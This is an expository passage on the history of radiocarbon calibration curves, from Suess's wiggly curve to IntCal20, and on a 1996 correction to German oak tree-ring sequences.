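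Researchers took a long time to agree on a curve. Suess drew his by hand, with many small wiggles, and said he had used "cosmic *schwung*" (roughly, verve). Others preferred smoother curves, on which each radiocarbon age corresponded to only one calendar date. In 1975 a statistician judged that the data didn't justify the wiggles, but more precise measurements of German oak then showed that the wiggles were real. According to Reimer, the researchers first officially recommended a common curve in 1985, and it appeared the following year.

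The current curve for the Northern Hemisphere is IntCal20. *Recent Developments in Calibration for Archaeological and Environmental Samples* reports that its tree rings go back 13,910 years and that the rest of the curve, which reaches back 55,000 years, relies on corals, cave deposits, plant remains and layered sediments.

Tree-ring sequences can also be wrong. In 1996 researchers compared two German oak sequences and found that one of them, which earlier curves had used, was missing 41 years. At one point they also used carbon-14 to place a sequence of old pines relative to the oaks, so the tree-ring check on carbon-14 depended partly on carbon-14 itself. Norton's arch illustrates this kind of mutual support. This support is safer than Gmelin's circle because the researchers used carbon-14 only to place the pine sequence, and the rings within it still gave an independent count of the years.
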